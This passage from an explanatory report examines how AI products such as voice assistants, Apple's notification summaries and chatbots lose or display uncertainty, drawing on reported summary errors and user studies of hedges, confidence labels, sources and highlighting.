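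Some of the other statements might have lost their attribution. Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained that they had not received subscriptions they had paid for. An overview that says "The publisher does not deliver" instead of "Some customers report missing deliveries" drops the source of such a complaint and presents it as an established fact. The order bars Google from asserting that the publishers fail to unlock digital content that customers have paid for, but it does not necessarily bar an overview from reporting that particular customers had complained.

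The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction and was not final when Connor reported it in June. Google said it would appeal. In the meantime, its overviews for similar searches had changed, and some now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

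## Voice assistants and notification summaries

Someone who doubts an AI Overview can open the pages it cites or scroll down to the ordinary results. A kitchen speaker gives an answer with no links or other results to check it against. It also can't colour a sentence or show a small "Hours might differ" note beside the time. The person hears the answer once, so any doubt has to be in the words or the voice. A notification on a locked phone is nearly as limited, because it has only a line or two, which people read at a glance.

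### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

A conventional voice assistant handles a question in four steps, and each can drop a different kind of doubt:

| Step | What it passes on | Doubt it can drop |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The question as text | The speaker's hesitation, and other words the speaker may have said |
| Language model | An answer as text | The model's confidence and the answers it rejected |
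| Shortening for speech | A sentence or two | Hedges, sources and failed checks |
| Synthetic voice | Sound | Any confidence score that the text does not put into words |

Speech recognisers can give each word a confidence score, but that score is lost if the language model receives only the transcript. Suppose someone asks when the museum opens on Monday. The recogniser gives "Sunday" a 55% chance and "Monday" 45%, so it passes on "Sunday". The model then finds Sunday's hours with 95% confidence. If the hours differ on the two days, the two scores together give only about a 52% chance (0.55 × 0.95) that the answer is right for the day the person meant. A product that used only the model's confidence would treat the answer as nearly certain.

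Nothing in the transcript points to an error, because a question about Sunday makes sense. If the model also received the recogniser's scores, it could reply with a question about which day the person meant. Even without the scores, the reply "On Sunday, it opens at ten" would let the person notice the mistake. A program that shortens replies might cut "On Sunday" as repetition, leaving "It opens at ten", which sounds like a correct answer to the original question.

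### Hesitation missing from the transcript

People also express doubt in how they speak. According to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026), doubtful speakers typically take longer to start, pause more, speak more slowly and end on a rising pitch. Their voices also tend to be quieter or less steady.

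Most vocal signs of uncertainty disappear when speech becomes text, and cleaning the transcript removes the "ums" as well. If a user says, "It opens at, um... eleven?", the model may receive "It opens at eleven." Telling an assistant to preserve hedges in its stored memories would not help here, because the transcript contains none.

Removing fillers and false starts often improves dictated text, such as an email. In a 2026 overview of its third generation of AI models, Apple reports that people preferred its new dictation system to the old one by 44.7% to 17.6%. They also preferred it on "Disfluency Handling". Apple does not define the term, but in dictation it usually means leaving out fillers and false starts. An assistant, however, could use them as evidence of how sure the speaker was.

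A product could measure hesitation from the recording instead. Martins and colleagues built a system that detects hesitant or ambivalent answers in videos, using only the soundtrack and an automatic transcript. They measured pauses, speed, pitch and loudness from the sound, partly because counts of fillers in automatic transcripts may be unreliable. On 525 test videos, they scored how well the system ranked hesitant answers above the others, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.835 to 0.875 when they added these measurements, added counts of hedges and conflicting feelings in the text, and averaged five versions of the system.

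The three changes were made together, so the result does not show how much the sound contributed. The videos are also about mixed feelings towards changing one's behaviour, which are different from doubt about a fact. But the approach suggests that a voice assistant could pass on a speaker's uncertainty with a simple note to the model that the speaker hesitated before "eleven".

Cleaned transcripts could also affect training. *Preserving Pragmatic Integrity*, a research proposal, suggests that models may become overconfident when trained on speech transcripts with the hesitations removed. The proposed study would compare original and cleaned transcripts of more than 700 interviews from a Brazilian television programme, but there are no results yet.

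### Doubt in a synthetic voice

A synthetic voice could express doubt without adding any words. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews research on what makes a speaker sound confident. This table combines its findings with the signs of doubt that Martins and colleagues list and with research on fillers:

| Cue | Sounds surer | Sounds less sure |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before answering | Short | Long |
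| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Pauses | Few and short | Many or long |
| Loudness | Loud | Quiet |
| Overall pitch | Low | High |
| Pitch at the end | Falling | Rising |
| Fillers | None | "Um" in mid-sentence |

The review reports that cues to confidence have the same effects in synthetic speech as in human speech. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes two experiments that support this. In the 2013 experiment, delays combined with fillers made listeners think a system was less certain of its answers. In the 2022 experiment, synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with a filler in the middle of a sentence, although other features of the voice also varied.

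Sounding doubtful can put users off. When Pfeifer and Bickmore tested an animated or spoken agent that said "uh" and "um" in 2009, some participants found the conversation more natural, but others thought a machine should speak fluently. The survey still suggests that fillers could be useful for expressing doubt where safety is at stake.

There is less evidence about what listeners do with these cues. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) notes that people find faster speech more credible and persuasive. However, most studies measure how confident the speaker sounds, and a listener might notice that a voice sounds hesitant but still believe that the museum opens at ten.

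The cues would also have to follow the model's confidence to be informative, so the voice software would need to receive some indication of that confidence along with the words "It opens at ten". A delay from a slow internet connection, or an "um" added to make the voice more natural, could make a reliable answer sound doubtful.

Users can now change some of these cues. iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Apple's announcement that people with recent iPhones can adjust how expressive Siri's voice is and how fast it speaks. A faster pace may make every answer sound surer, including the wrong ones. A product that used slow speech to signal doubt would need to speak more slowly than the pace the user had chosen.

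The new voices belong to Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple released in September 2026 and that MacDailyNews describes in *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026). In Apple's tests, listeners rated the new speech model 4.15 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.87 for the old one. Apple reports no test of whether listeners could tell a doubtful answer from a certain one. Its graders also assess whether its models' replies are truthful, but the overview gives no separate score for truthfulness and no rate of "I don't know" replies.

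Tests of written chatbots can't fill this gap on their own. They measure how often a model guesses, but they don't detect a misheard word such as "Monday" or a hedge that the product cut before reading the answer aloud.

### Apple's news notifications

Apple has had to withdraw a feature of Apple Intelligence, its collection of AI features, that combined several alerts from an app into one very short summary. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of a health insurance company, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had.

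BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* also describes an earlier error in a summary of *New York Times* alerts. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* adds two from January 2025, and Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, lists others attributed to *The Washington Post*:

| Claim in the summary | What had happened | Type of error |
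|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu arrested | A court had issued a warrant for his arrest | Lost qualifier |
| Luke Littler won the darts world championship | He had won his semi-final | Lost qualifier |
| Senate confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio | It had not yet done so | Possibly a lost qualifier |
| Rafael Nadal, a Brazilian, came out as gay | The story was apparently about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva | False merge or invention |
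| Senate confirmed Rubio's replacement as senator | Florida's governor had chosen the replacement | False merge or invention |
| Luigi Mangione shot himself | He had not | False merge or invention |
| Pete Hegseth fired | He had not been | False merge or invention |

Some of these labels are uncertain because not all of the original alerts are available. For example, the Mangione summary may have confused the accused man with the victim, and the Senate summary may have come from an alert about confirmation hearings.

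The summaries left out the words that limited each claim, much as the summaries of medical trials left out how long a trial had lasted. None of the known originals had a hedge that the summary removed, since the court had definitely issued the warrant and Littler had definitely won the semi-final.

Readers also lost evidence about who had written the claim. The summaries appeared under the news organisation's name and logo, with only a small icon to show that Apple's software had produced them. A reader who trusted the BBC therefore had good reason to believe a claim that its journalists had not written.

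Apple did not respond to the BBC until January 2025. It first promised an update that would "further clarify" when a notification was a summary, according to Tech.co's *Apple Promises to 'Improve' AI News Labelling After Complaints*. A clearer label would have corrected the false impression about who wrote the summary, but not the false claim that Netanyahu had been arrested.

Later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that summaries for other apps continued, displayed in italics. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said the news feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. In the same article, Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute said that companies have no systematic way to guarantee this without human oversight.

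The feature returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users now see a red warning when they choose which apps to summarise: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that only the news and entertainment category has this warning. 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* reports that the summaries are labelled and in italics, and that users can turn them off for each app. Apple also acknowledges in the setup screen that the feature will sometimes misrepresent the original, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*.

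Early reports on the revived feature were mixed. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described some of the new summaries as funny or confusing. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* said its writer had seen no reports of new errors after a month. The lack of reports is weak evidence of improvement, because each phone summarises a different combination of alerts and most errors may never reach a journalist.

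The terms seem to have changed little in 2026. Pearl describes the red warning as still in place in August, and Apple's iOS 27 release notes mention no change to news summaries. According to Apple's guide to visionOS 27, its headset software, users can still choose which apps to summarise. Apple is extending the idea to other alerts, and iOS 27 combines related notifications from household devices. Apple is also reportedly negotiating to pay publishers for news that Siri can use. Licensed articles could give Siri better sources but might not prevent summary errors, since the BBC's headlines were accurate before Apple's software summarised them.

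### Messages that leave something open

The 2025 suspension did not cover personal messages, where a summary can state as fact something the message left unclear. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, used more than 70,000 short texts to test the model that Apple runs on its devices. Each text mentioned two people with different jobs and used a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of cases, the summary assigned the pronoun to one of them, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes.

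This is closer to lost uncertainty than most of the news errors, because the original text supported two readings and the summary kept one. A second test used 900 texts that left other facts open. In one, described in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, one of two clients had tested positive, but the text did not specify which. The summary attributed the result to the client identified as gay. Apple's model invented such a link in 15% of cases, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of its size, so a small model does not have to make this mistake as often as Apple's does.

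The percentages do not measure how often real notifications go wrong. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* points out that the researchers wrote the texts to be ambiguous and ran them through Apple's tools for developers. Real messages may contain fewer unclear pronouns. Apple has introduced a new generation of models since the test.

### Whether a short message has room for doubt

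The news errors give little support to the argument that a notification or a spoken reply is too short for a caveat. "Netanyahu arrested" has 18 characters, and "Warrant for Netanyahu" has 21. Adding "semi-final" to the Littler summary would have taken 11 more characters, including the space. Another Apple summary that same day had room to describe Littler correctly as facing Michael van Gerwen in the final.

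A single hedge adds little time to a spoken answer. At 150 words a minute, "It opens at ten" takes 1.6 seconds and "It probably opens at ten" takes 2. The model's full answer in the museum example, which mentions the failed check of this year's hours, takes almost 7. The extra time matters if someone asks many questions a day, and a listener may forget the start of a long caveat before it ends.

The short hedge leaves out why the answer is doubtful, which the person may need to know to decide what to do. The assistant can offer to explain, so that people hear the reason only if they want it: "It probably opens at ten. Shall I explain why I'm not sure?" The product must then keep the reason after giving the short answer. The assistant should also make the offer only when the model is unsure, or the offer will be as uninformative as a general warning. Apple's red warning has another drawback,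 because verifying every summary takes up much of the time the summaries were meant to save.

As with the false health advice in AI Overviews, a hedge would not have fixed the Mangione summary. If a product can't check a summary against the original alerts, it can show the alerts themselves, which editors have already kept short. The user then has more to read but doesn't see errors introduced by summarizing.

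## How people respond to displayed uncertainty

An uncertainty signal that survives every handoff is useful only if it changes what people do. When a product says "probably" before a museum's opening time, people should phone the museum more often when the time is wrong than when it is right. A signal that makes people doubt every answer equally will reduce overreliance, but it will also make them reject correct answers.

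### Hedges in the answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how hedges affected 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could use other sources. One AI group saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges at the start of half the answers, with one group seeing a first-person form ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and the other an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no evidence about whether an answer was right.

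| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time. About 93% of the people without the AI reported searching the web for an answer, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

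Random hedges can raise accuracy by making people check more. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They were right on about 74% of the questions with unhedged answers, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models, but it suggests that hedging half of the answers made people more careful with the rest.

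That extra care helped because the AI was so often wrong. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, but raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If the effects were the same for a better system that got 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, hedging all 1,000 would prevent about 8 mistakes (100 × 0.084) and cause 27 new ones (900 × 0.030). Hedging every answer would prevent as many mistakes as it caused only if the system was wrong about 26% of the time.

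If the same system hedged 80 of its wrong answers and 90 of its right ones, the hedges would correct about 7 mistakes and cause about 3. The effect sizes behind these estimates come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But they illustrate how the same hedge could help users of one product and harm users of another. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging lowered people's acceptance of answers without improving their accuracy.

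Small differences in wording can also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They relied on it 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 92% after "I'm quite sure it's", and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gaps between similar phrases may be partly due to chance.

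### What readers infer from an explanation

A model's internal confidence can be informative even when the reader learns nothing from it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, using only the question and the model's explanation.

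People shown ordinary explanations were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. People understood the hedges, since their estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at spotting errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence. If a product deletes the hedge from a long explanation, users would therefore lose a reason for doubt but still see text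 that raises their confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. These came from the second experiment, not from a test of a new system on new people. In the matched judgments, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. Across those experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is correct. Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why hedges helped them, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

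### What people think "confidence" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared labels, percentages, wording and sources in three studies of Americans who already used AI. They began in March 2025 by interviewing eight people aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what that meant. Applied to the museum answer, the main interpretations would lead to different actions:

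| Meaning given to "85% confident" | What the person might conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | The museum may open at another time |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | One detail is wrong, perhaps the closing time |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The hours are as reliable as the source |
| The system has already checked the answer | There is no need to phone |

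Several people moved between meanings during a single interview. The last interpretation is the most dangerous, because people take a warning that 15 in 100 such answers are wrong as a reason not to check. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage could then increase overreliance. Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact, but some objected that percentages were vague unless the product explained how it arrived at them.

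In May 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,000 adults. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, and people more often searched online or looked at the sources. So if a product gives its confidence only on request, few of the people who say they want that information will get it.

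The third study, in June 2025, was an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot had one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a small label giving high or low confidence
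- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check.

People rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated their trust and overall impression again. As in Kim's experiment, right and wrong answers were equally likely to come with high confidence.

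People shown a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for people shown a low-confidence one. Average ratings were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The indicator was unrelated to whether the answer was right, yet it affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

The choice of design mattered even less. Before people knew whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot most when it had a small confidence label and least when it had a percentage, despite what the interviewees had said about percentages, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations. Once they knew, the design had no detectable effect on trust, whereas trust differed by about 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers.

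The effect probably disappeared because people no longer need confidence as a clue once they know whether an answer is right. Indicators may still be useful in real products, where most users have to act before they find out. Someone planning a trip needs to know how reliable the opening time is before leaving home.

Trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues report that confident wrong answers caused the most extreme falls. Users may therefore later lose more trust in a product that shows high confidence too freely than in one that shows uncertainty.

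The experiment could not show which design best helps people decide. A useful indicator should raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, but these indicators did not depend on whether the answer was right. The comparison between designs also averaged the results for high and low confidence. People saw a single static image and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to pay attention to it.

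The results for medical questions are hard to interpret too. People rated the medical answers as less accurate, and Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators have less influence when the stakes are high. However, they found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high or low confidence. All the medical answers, even those shown without an indicator, also advised people to consult a professional, so nobody saw a medical answer without some caution.

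### Sources and whether people open them

Sources let people check an answer, but their mere presence can also be reassuring. In Warren's experiment, people who saw sources with matching wording gave the highest ratings for whether they had enough information to judge the answer, averaging 3.50 compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble. The sources were only pictures that nobody could open, so the ratings can't reflect what the sources contained.

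Kim and colleagues found that people in the groups with AI answers said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have exaggerated. Others may have read only the titles, since one participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Links can therefore make an answer seem confirmed even to someone who opens none of them.

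A hedge might prompt people to check an answer's source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study in which six people saw answers to quiz questions and could click a button to view the source. They opened the source 30% of the time when the answer had no hedge and 70% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure". After viewing the source, they accepted 58% of answers whose source was relevant and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

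Six people are too few to estimate the size of these effects. The study also deliberately made half of the answers wrong for each kind of source, so accepting the answers with relevant sources would not necessarily have made anyone more accurate. Even so, the pilot suggests that it is reasonable to show a hedge together with a source, because the hedge gives people a reason to check the answer and they can use the source to do so.

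### Marking the whole answer, each step or each word

A single confidence score doesn't tell the reader which part of an answer is doubtful. More detailed marks might help, but Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that they can also make people check less. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. People could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. There were 48 people in each of four groups:

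| Where the marks appeared | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| On the whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| On each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| On each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Word-level marks significantly increased agreement with the AI. Marks on the whole answer or on each step left agreement about the same but made people less sure of their own answers. None of the marks improved accuracy, and the small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

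The word-level marks raised agreement with the AI whether or not it was right, from 82.7% to 88.6% for correct answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The marks seem to have made the AI more persuasive without helping people find its mistakes.

Step-level marks, by contrast, led people to check outside sources less often. People who saw them opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no marks, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The paper gives inconsistent click rates in places, so the size of the drop in link opening is less certain than its direction. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the marks as a substitute for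 outside evidence.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the marks' position, because each version also used a different method and a different picture:

| Marks | Source of the uncertainty | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A number stated by the model | A red bar |
| Each step | Numbers stated by the model and then adjusted | A diagram of arguments for and against |
| Each word | Token probabilities | Red shading, darker for more doubt |

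The researchers argue that a realistic test needs these differences because each level of detail calls for its own methods. But a reader can't tell how much of the drop in checking came from marking individual steps and how much from the diagram. A set of arguments for and against an answer might discourage people from searching even without uncertainty scores.

Shading words by their token probabilities also doesn't show whether a claim is true. If most words in "The museum opens at ten" are unshaded, the sentence may look reliable even when "ten" is a guess. Some participants used the shading to decide where to look, while others called it "visual noise".

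### Highlights that point to a useful check

In an earlier study, highlighting low-probability tokens also did not help programmers. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had 30 programmers correct faulty code written by an OpenAI model. The study compared plain code with two kinds of highlighting, one marking the tokens the model had given the lowest probability and the other marking the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

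In one of their examples, the model chose a suitable name for a function, but the name had a low probability because many others would also have been suitable. Elsewhere, the model wrote 1 instead of −1. Low-probability highlighting marked the harmless name, whereas edit highlighting marked the mistake.

Programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the code they were likely to edit was highlighted. Highlighting the code to which the model gave low probability was no better than no highlighting on various measures. Programmers strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought might distract them.

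However, the edit predictions relied on corrections that a product would not have. The researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, then highlighted the tokens those programmers changed most often. The result shows that highlighting likely errors is useful when the predictions are good, but not that a product can make good predictions for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest learning them from records of how large numbers of programmers edit AI-written code.

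U-Lens, a system for checking long answers, marks and ranks doubtful words, sentences and passages, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests a way to check it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested it on 18 people, who each had to check two AI-written articles before passing them to a teammate and could make only five checks per article. For one article they used U-Lens, and for the other they saw a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence.

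| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgments about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate | 2.75 of 5 | 3.59 of 5 |

The improvement in correct judgments was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Both versions scored individual claims with the same program, so the gain did not come from a better estimate of the model's uncertainty. It could have come from the ranking, the explanations, the finer marks or the suggestions, because the study tested them together. People took the main recommended action in 43 of 90 checks, so they did not simply obey the suggestions.

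The study used sentence labels as the comparison, so it doesn't show how either version compares with an unmarked article. The researchers also left out articles that were almost free of errors or full of them, which made it easier for a ranked list to be useful.

Some participants saw drawbacks to having their attention directed. Six worried that the marks interrupted their reading or made them understand the article as a whole less well. One admitted to reading the unmarked parts less carefully, and another would never have checked a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. When a product marks some claims as doubtful, people may assume that it has checked all the others.

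### Reasons to leave uncertainty out

User studies offer some evidence that displayed uncertainty clutters the screen, reduces trust and makes a product seem weak, but less than a product team worried about these effects might expect.

Showing uncertainty can add clutter and slow people down. Eight of the 18 people who used U-Lens thought its explanations were too long or repetitive. In Kim's experiment, people spent an average of 2.23 minutes on a question when the answer had an impersonal hedge, compared with 1.84 when it did not. But although U-Lens put more information on the screen than the sentence labels did, people finished sooner with it and found the task less mentally demanding, rating the demand at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the labels. The problem seems to be information that leaves people to work out what to do, which supports showing fewer and more specific warnings.

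The effect of hedges on trust depends on how trust is measured. Kim and colleagues found that hedges made no significant difference to how capable and honest people thought the AI was. First-person hedges did reduce people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, while impersonal hedges left it at 3.36. But being less willing to use a system that is wrong half the time may be sensible, and a team that counted the drop only as a loss would have a reason to hide the system's errors.

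People also tolerate uncertainty in information that does not come from AI. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Telling people that a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. But Warren's participants trusted percentages least. The results are not directly comparable, because one study tested published facts and the other a chatbot's confidence in its own answer, but they are a reason not to assume that numbers always preserve trust.

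Displaying uncertainty can increase trust. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted an answer more and found it easier to check when highlighting showed how factual each part was. In another study they cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. How much people should trust a product depends on how often it is correct, so neither higher nor lower trust is good in itself.

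The fear that hedging makes a product seem weak has some basis. One of Kim's participants found the AI "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. When the hedges were in the first person, 20.7% of people attributed them to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges. With impersonal hedges, people more often blamed conflicting evidence or a difficult question. But first-person hedges also improved people's answers more, so a team that chose impersonal ones to protect its image might lose part of that benefit.

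A product can also sound confident without anyone on the team deciding to leave out the uncertainty, because models often don't hedge even when they are uncertain.

These studies can't show whether hedging drives customers away. Kim's participants used the system for about 20 minutes and then filled in a questionnaire. Xing predicts that users would abandon ChatGPT if it often admitted ignorance, which concerns their behaviour over weeks or months. The prediction is also about abstentions, which give users less than a hedged answer does.

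Withholding doubtful answers would avoid both clutter and hedging, but it would also remove many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which withholding answers based on a well-calibrated confidence score reduces the error rate from 25% to 5% but discards more than half of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, people would lose at least 375 correct ones. If the product displayed the doubtful answers with a warning, people could still use them and check those that mattered.

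### What a designer can infer

A display can't make an uninformative signal useful. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. If nearly every answer has the same high number beside it, no choice of colour or position will help people find the mistakes. A designer should first check whether the signal differs between right and wrong answers, and leave it out if it doesn't.

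An informative signal can still fail if people misunderstand it. People disagree about what "85% confident" means, so a product that has measured its accuracy on similar questions could instead write, "About 85 in 100 answers like this are correct." Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents and where it comes from, but they did not test whether this works.

People also need a way to act on the doubt. Steyvers' participants could recognise doubtful answers but had no way to find better ones. If the museum displayed "I couldn't confirm this year's holiday hours" beside a phone number, people would know what to check and could call to check it. This would probably help more than shading the word "ten", although no study has compared the two.

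The warning has to appear where people will notice it before they act, not behind a "Show more" button. It also shouldn't appear on every answer, because Kim's results suggest that indiscriminate hedging does more harm than good once a system is usually right.

A product that marks only some claims should explain what a missing mark means. Suppose it checks the opening time but not the ticket price, and highlights only the time as uncertain. The price will look safer, although nobody has checked it. The product could label the price "not checked" to remove this false reason for confidence.

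Microsoft's design guidance offers both "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…" as possible wordings. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises teams to test them with their own users. The word-level marks in Villavicencio's study, for example, were meant to warn people but made them more likely to agree with wrong answers.

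## Formats that carry uncertainty through a product

A screen can show "I couldn't confirm this year's hours" only if that information reaches the screen's software. A product can carry it there in several forms:

| Carrier | Museum example | What it keeps | What can read it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge in prose | "It probably opens at ten" | Rough strength of the doubt, and the reason if the text gives one | People and language models | A few words, which any rewrite may remove |
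| Single number | 0.7 | A ranking of answers, if the number is informative | Almost any software | Calculating and explaining the number |
| Labelled field | `certainty: unconfirmed` | A category of doubt, with the source and date if they have fields too | Language models, and software built to use the field | Changing every form and database on the route |
| List of alternatives | 10:00 (70%), 11:00 (30%) | The other possible answers | Software that accepts lists | Extra work at every later step |
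| Internal model values | Dozens of numbers for each answer | Detail about how the evidence supports each answer | A program trained for that particular model | Access to the model's internals, and training |

A product can switch formats between steps. For example, a smart speaker can turn the field `certainty: unconfirmed` into a spoken hedge. But it can't recover a list of possible opening times from the word "probably", so the early steps should use a format that holds everything the later ones need.

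### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

The form of a note matters when a model has to shorten it. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote 60 invented claims in two ways, with the same source and the same degree of certainty in both. For the museum, the two versions would be:

```
The museum opens at ten (per last year's website; unconfirmed)

The museum opens at ten
SOURCE: last year's website
CERTAINTY: unconfirmed
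```

A model then compressed eight notes, one of which contained the claim, with a limit of either 25 or 12 words. In a separate request, the same model received only the compressed text and classified the claim as stated as fact, stated with a qualification, or missing.

Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved a claim's uncertain status in 30.3% of trials with labelled fields and 14.4% with bracketed asides. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. With Haiku, labelled fields did better than bracketed asides on 37 claims and worse on two. With Sonnet, they did better on 30 and worse on eight.

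An earlier test of ten claims, all about office work, had found a gap of just 3.7 points on each model, which could have been chance. Kwon therefore wrote another 60 claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The results were 28.6% and 13.1%, almost the same as before.

Even the better format usually failed with Haiku. Combining both word limits, its results were:

| Result | Labelled field | Bracketed aside |
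|---|---|---|
| Kept the claim and its uncertainty | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Kept the claim as plain fact | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Dropped the claim | 55.3% | 63.3% |

Most of the failures with labelled fields were missing claims. A limit of 12 words for eight notes leaves one and a half words for each, so no format could have kept them all. If a claim is missing, the assistant may have to look up the museum's hours again, but a claim stored as plain fact can send someone to the museum when it is closed. Among the claims that remained, Haiku kept the uncertainty in 68% of those with labels and 39% of those with asides.

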